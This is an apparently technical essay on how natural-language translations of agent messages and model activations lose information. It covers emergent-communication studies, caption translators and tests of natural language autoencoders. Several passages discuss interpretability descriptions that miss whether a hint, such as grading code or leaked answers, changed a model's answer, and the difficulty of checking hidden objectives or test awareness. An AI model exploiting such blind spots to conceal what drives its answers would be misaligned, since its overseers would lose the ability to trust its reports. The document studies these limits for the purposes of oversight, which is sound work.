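### Rare warnings hardly affect an average

Suppose the scout's battery is low on 5 percent of trips instead of half. The entropy of the battery fact is then

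$$0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05}+0.95\log_2\frac{1}{0.95}=0.29\text{ bits}.$$

The aisle and the load still account for 1 bit each, so the signals convey 2.29 bits and the English glosses convey 2. Effectiveness is therefore 87 percent, up from 67 percent when the battery was low half the time. The glosses have not changed, and a supervisor who reads them still never gets a low-battery warning.

The loss varies greatly between trips. After every gloss, a calibrated reader assigns a 5 percent probability to a low battery. Compared with someone who has the signal, this reader loses only 0.07 bits when the battery is fine, but $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, when it is low. If the battery is low on only one trip in a hundred, the glosses score 96 percent and the loss on that one trip is 6.64 bits. Omitting a warning therefore lowers the score less when the warning is rarer.

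Small tests make this worse. If the battery is low on one trip in a hundred, a sample of 50 reports will contain no low-battery trips about 60 percent of the time, and the glosses will then look complete.

### Features nobody thought to name

Residual information cannot reflect a distinction missing from the list of states. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) looked for such distinctions in how agents represent pictures internally, rather than in the symbols they send.

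They rebuilt the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues and trained 100 pairs of agents from different random starting points. The agents received each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a network trained to recognise objects, so information about the object was readily available. Ninety-six pairs learned to communicate.

The researchers then took about 4,600 new pictures and calculated the similarity of every two pictures using the original numbers, the speaker's internal vectors and the listener's internal vectors. This gave three lists of similarities, and two lists that rank the pairs of pictures in the same order have a correlation of 1. The speaker's and listener's lists had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the list from the original numbers. In the four pairs of agents that failed, the two agents' lists correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with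 the original (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener). Four failures are a small sample, but they are consistent with the idea that the successful agents moved away from the input together.

Some of the shifts are hard to describe in words. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the speaker, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. On average, pictures of the same object became less alike. If the agents had merely stopped making distinctions the game didn't require, such as between one avocado and another, these pictures should have become more alike.

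Lazaridou and colleagues had also designed a harder game to encourage agents to use symbols for concepts. In it, the listener sees different photographs of the same two objects, so if the speaker sees a beaver, the listener sees another beaver. Only 19 of Bouchacourt and Baroni's 100 pairs learned this version. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested the best pair from each game on both games, and on random numbers in place of photographs. The table shows the percentage of rounds won. Guessing would win 50%.

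| Game used in training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Random noise depicts no objects, so a gloss that names an object cannot explain the agents' wins on noise. The agents trained on the same photographs did much better on noise than on new photographs of the same objects.

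Bouchacourt and Baroni also showed the speaker 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and swapped which one was the target. The speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 percent of the pairs. They conclude that the symbol expresses a comparison between the two inputs rather than a fixed property of the target. A code for fixed properties could also produce this result, but only if it used nearly all of its 100 symbols about equally often.

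If the conclusion is right, an accurate gloss would be something like "the target has more of property 17 than the other picture", where property 17 has no English name. Someone who looked through the photographs a symbol was used for would be more likely to write "living thing". That gloss could be right for many rounds, because living and non-living things probably differ in their low-level properties too. A score based on a list of objects would overrate it.

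### A fluent translator writes likely captions

A translator that has learned what captions usually contain can write a plausible one from very little. Levy and colleagues trained theirs, without matched texts, in three steps:

1. They started with a language model trained on a large amount of English.
2. They continued training on the agents' recorded messages, so that the model represented English and the code in a shared space of vectors.
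3. They had the model translate back and forth between the two, rewarding it when a text survived the round trip, and also had it repair texts with missing or shuffled words.

The messages had six symbols each, from a vocabulary of 64, and described photographs of everyday scenes.

Levy and colleagues compared the translations with human captions using BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. They also used CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a text fits a picture.

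| What the model translated | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Code from games with random distractors | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Code from games with distractors from the target's category | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Code from games with distractors from the target's broad group | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Code from games with distractors from various other categories | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Messages from untrained agents | 0.07 | 0.151 |
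| Chinese captions | 5.65 | not given |

The learned codes scored slightly higher than Chinese, which sounds impressive until one sees the Chinese translations. A caption about two zebras strolling through grassland became a sentence about a herd of elephants crossing a lush green field. It is fluent and has the right theme, but the animal is wrong. (The Chinese captions were also far fewer than the English ones, which made the task harder.)

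The translations from the agents' codes have similar faults. A woman with a tennis racket became a man, a black shirt became blue, and a truck became a bus. These examples come from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical ones are presumably worse.

It is unclear whether the code conveyed "blue" or nothing about shirts. Levy and colleagues report an average message entropy of 6.8 to 9.3 for the four kinds of game, presumably in bits, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly 110 to 620 equally likely messages. A ten-word caption that specifies a person, a garment, its colour, an object and a setting distinguishes among far more possibilities. Much of the detail must therefore come from the translator's knowledge of captions, and when such a detail happens to be right, it is counted in the code's score.

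The comparison with untrained agents does not correct for this. None of the word sequences in the untrained agents' translations appeared in the English training text, so the output was probably not normal English, and almost any fluent caption would have beaten it. The gap between 0.07 and 6 or 9 BLEU points therefore doesn't show how much of the score depends on the message. On the CLIP ratings, real captions scored 0.29, and the translations covered only 18 to 29 percent of the distance from the untrained baseline to that score.

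### Easy alternatives flatter a gloss

In the warehouse where all eight states are equally likely, a supervisor tests the glosses by giving a reader one gloss and two states, the true one and another drawn at random from the other seven. Six of the seven contradict the gloss, so the reader rejects them. The seventh differs from the true state only in the battery, so the reader guesses. The expected success rate is 6.5 out of 7, or 93 percent. If the wrong state always differs only in the battery, the success rate is 50 percent with the same glosses and reader.

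Denamganaï ran both kinds of test on natural language autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The material was 96 real conversations with a chatbot for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. Each line-up took four steps:

1. A language model read the conversation and wrote a true account, one or two sentences long, of its topic, its genre, what the user did or what the assistant did.
2. The same model wrote up to eight rival accounts by changing one or two claims. In one conversation, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one.
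3. Filters removed any rival that sounded unnatural or whose new words appeared in the conversation. A judge with the transcript also had to prefer the true account, whichever of the two it read first.
4. A different language model, acting as judge, read the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that the description supported.

The score is the share of rivals ranked below the true account, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In the easy version, the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. Telling the true account from these is *identification*, and telling it from altered versions of itself is *discrimination*.

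A line-up can give away its own answer, because edited sentences may read slightly oddly next to the original. Denamganaï measured this by repeating every test with the description of a different conversation. The result is the *shuffled-evidence floor*, the score a judge reaches without relevant evidence. What the right description adds is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}},$$

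the share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score that it closes. These are the results for Qwen:

| What the judge read | Alternatives | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Other conversations | 0.857 | 0.465 | 73% |
| Description | One or two claims changed | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Transcript | Other conversations | 0.970 | 0.441 | 95% |
| Transcript | One or two claims changed | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

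The descriptions were good enough to find the right conversation but helped little in rejecting a false account of it. More than half of the 0.615 score's advantage over guessing came from the line-up itself. Without the floor for comparison, that score would look like a modest success.

When Denamganaï paraphrased the true account so that it no longer shared wording with the rivals, the gain from the description was still 12 percent, while the gain from the transcript fell to 92 percent. Gemma's descriptions did about twice as well, with gains of 26 percent on the original wording and 25 percent on the paraphrase. The judge did use what it read, since its score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï planted a nonsense word in both the Qwen description and the true account.

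The floor is an imperfect control because a description of the wrong conversation may mislead the judge, which would lower the floor and make the gain look larger. The transcript's near-perfect score is also partly due to the filters, which had already removed rivals that a judge with the transcript might accept.

The message here is the activation, not the transcript, so the difference between 12 and 99.7 percent does not measure what the translation lost. A single activation near the end of a long conversation may no longer encode whether the adventure involved time travel. Denamganaï trained a linear probe to predict a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation. The predicted summary gave a gain of 17 percent on the original wording and 5 percent on the paraphrase, compared with 81 and 60 percent for the exact summary. So the activation may lack most of these details, although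 a general-purpose linear probe could also have missed them.

Comparing the autoencoder's descriptions with another translator's suggests that both leave something out. Denamganaï asked an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, to describe the same Gemma activations, and found that the autoencoder's descriptions did not support 71 percent of the concepts in the oracle's answers. Of the concepts in the autoencoder's descriptions, 84 percent had no support in the oracle's answers. Some of these unmatched concepts may be inventions, but if even a fair number are correct, neither text is close to complete.

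### Whether a hint changed the answer

Denamganaï's other experiment concerned a fact that the activation did contain. The models received each multiple-choice question once without a hint and then once with each of four hints that pointed to a wrong option. They answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, grading code and information from unauthorised access.

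Suppose the model answers B without a hint and D when the prompt says the professor favours D. The hint caused the change to D. If the prompt instead says the professor favours B, the model answers B, as it would have without the hint. In both cases the model gives the hinted letter, so a judge would need to see the run without a hint to tell them apart, and no judge saw that run.

A probe on the activation just before the answer could partly separate the two cases. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 73 percent of the time for Qwen on general-knowledge questions and 72 percent on questions about hazardous science and cybersecurity. For Gemma, the figures were 87 and 76 percent. By Fano's inequality, 73 percent accuracy requires at least 0.16 bits of information per pair, so the signal in Qwen was real but may have been modest. Denamganaï had picked this position as the best of nine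 for Qwen, which biases Qwen's figures slightly upward. This bias doesn't affect Gemma's figures, because the position was already fixed.

None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations at that position, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No method of reading the descriptions closed more than about 8 percent of the gap.

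Someone who knew the correct answers could score 0.82 on the general-knowledge questions without any information about the model, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the comparison hints often pointed to a right one. Denamganaï therefore also scored the cases where every hint was wrong, where knowing the answers doesn't help. On the strictest set, the probe still reached 0.84 for Qwen, though on only 14 questions, and readers of the descriptions still gained very little.

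This is better evidence of loss in translation than the line-ups, because the activation held information that the descriptions did not convey. However, it covers only one position per answer. At the end of the hint, Qwen's descriptions did echo the hint's content, but they did so whether or not the hint later changed the answer. A supervisor reading them would learn that there was a hint, but not whether it affected the answer.

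### Identifying a state is not explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective makes such gaps unsurprising. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the claim about bad news leaves the reconstruction just as good. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the vector. Training therefore rewards a description for identifying the activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does.

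Researchers can test what an activation does by intervening on it. Šekrst and Geld cite earlier work in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If "Texas" had been the wrong description of that feature, the experiment could have shown it.

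One objection is that the words in a description clearly affect the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of a model about to finish a rhyming couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse". They steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, and it then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word selected a different region of activation space, and that the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, showed what that region does.

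Their reply is right about the score, but like the relabelling proof, it shows only what the score cannot guarantee. Nobody seems to have measured how often trained autoencoders misdescribe an activation's role. The deletion tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues covered only claims about the text.

Measured in bits, a description that identified an activation exactly would leave no residual information, because someone with a copy of the model could rebuild the activation and find out what it does. A person with only the description could not do this, so for them the description would lack usable information about the activation's role. A test with human readers would reveal this gap only if that role were on the list of states.

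### When a theme is enough

Incomplete glosses can still be useful. Someone sorting through thousands of activations to decide which to examine closely mainly needs to know what each is about, and the descriptions did well at identification. Anthropic's advice to read for themes and check the findings fits this use. Šekrst and Geld recount a case in which a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions suggested that the model was relying on a stored answer, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features confirmed this.

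The model may also no longer have needed some of the missing detail. The activations in the line-ups came from two tokens before the end of the conversation, when the model had almost nothing left to write. Whether the adventure involved time travel could hardly affect its next word. The same doubt applies to the hint, since the probe shows only that the activation contained a trace of the hint's effect, not that anything later in the model used it. If nothing later used the trace, omitting it matters no more than omitting what receivers in the small games ignored.

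This defence works only for someone who already knows what the receiver uses, which the gloss can't show. The scout's glosses give an accurate theme on every trip, and on 95 percent of trips the battery makes no difference to the carrier. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar problem with the advice to check themes independently. For a hidden objective in a deployed model, there may be nothing to check the theme against. Even for awareness of being tested, the available checks show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That difference could reflect artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

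### Checks that expose each cause

To expose losses in rare states, experimenters can report the loss for each state alongside the average. The scout's glosses lose 0.07 bits when the battery is fine and 4.32 bits when it is low. Experimenters can also use a test set with equal numbers of low and charged batteries, which lowers the glosses' score from 87 to 67 percent.

Researchers can look for features the gloss doesn't name by repeating Bouchacourt and Baroni's test, in which the sender gets inputs with no nameable content. If the receiver still succeeds, the gloss has probably missed at least part of what the messages convey. Researchers can then swap messages that share a gloss and check whether the receiver responds differently, which shows which messages to examine for the missing feature.

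The shuffled-evidence floor would be a better baseline for likely detail than an untrained one. The experimenter gives the working translator a message about the wrong picture and scores the translation against the right picture's captions. Any points it still earns come from writing typical captions. Levy and colleagues also suggest translating the English back into the code and giving the result to the receiver to test how well it preserves the original message. If the English had lost the camera angle, the receiver should do worse. But translation into the code was itself unreliable, with BLEU scores from 15 to 39 depending on the game, so a failure might come from the return translation. The return translator should also be trained separately, because two translators trained together could pass the test by using English in a way only they understand.

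If the wrong alternatives in a test are too easy to rule out, the test needs alternatives that differ from the truth in a single claim, and the floor should be subtracted from the score. Running a probe on the message, as Denamganaï did, can also show whether a fact missing from the gloss was in the message at all.

Claims about an activation's effects need a further test. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim and rebuilding the activation. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim, which remains unverified. If it changes, the experimenter can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Even a positive result can leave it unclear what the activation represents. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and steered the model accordingly, its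 choices changed. Šekrst and Geld point out that this shows the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.
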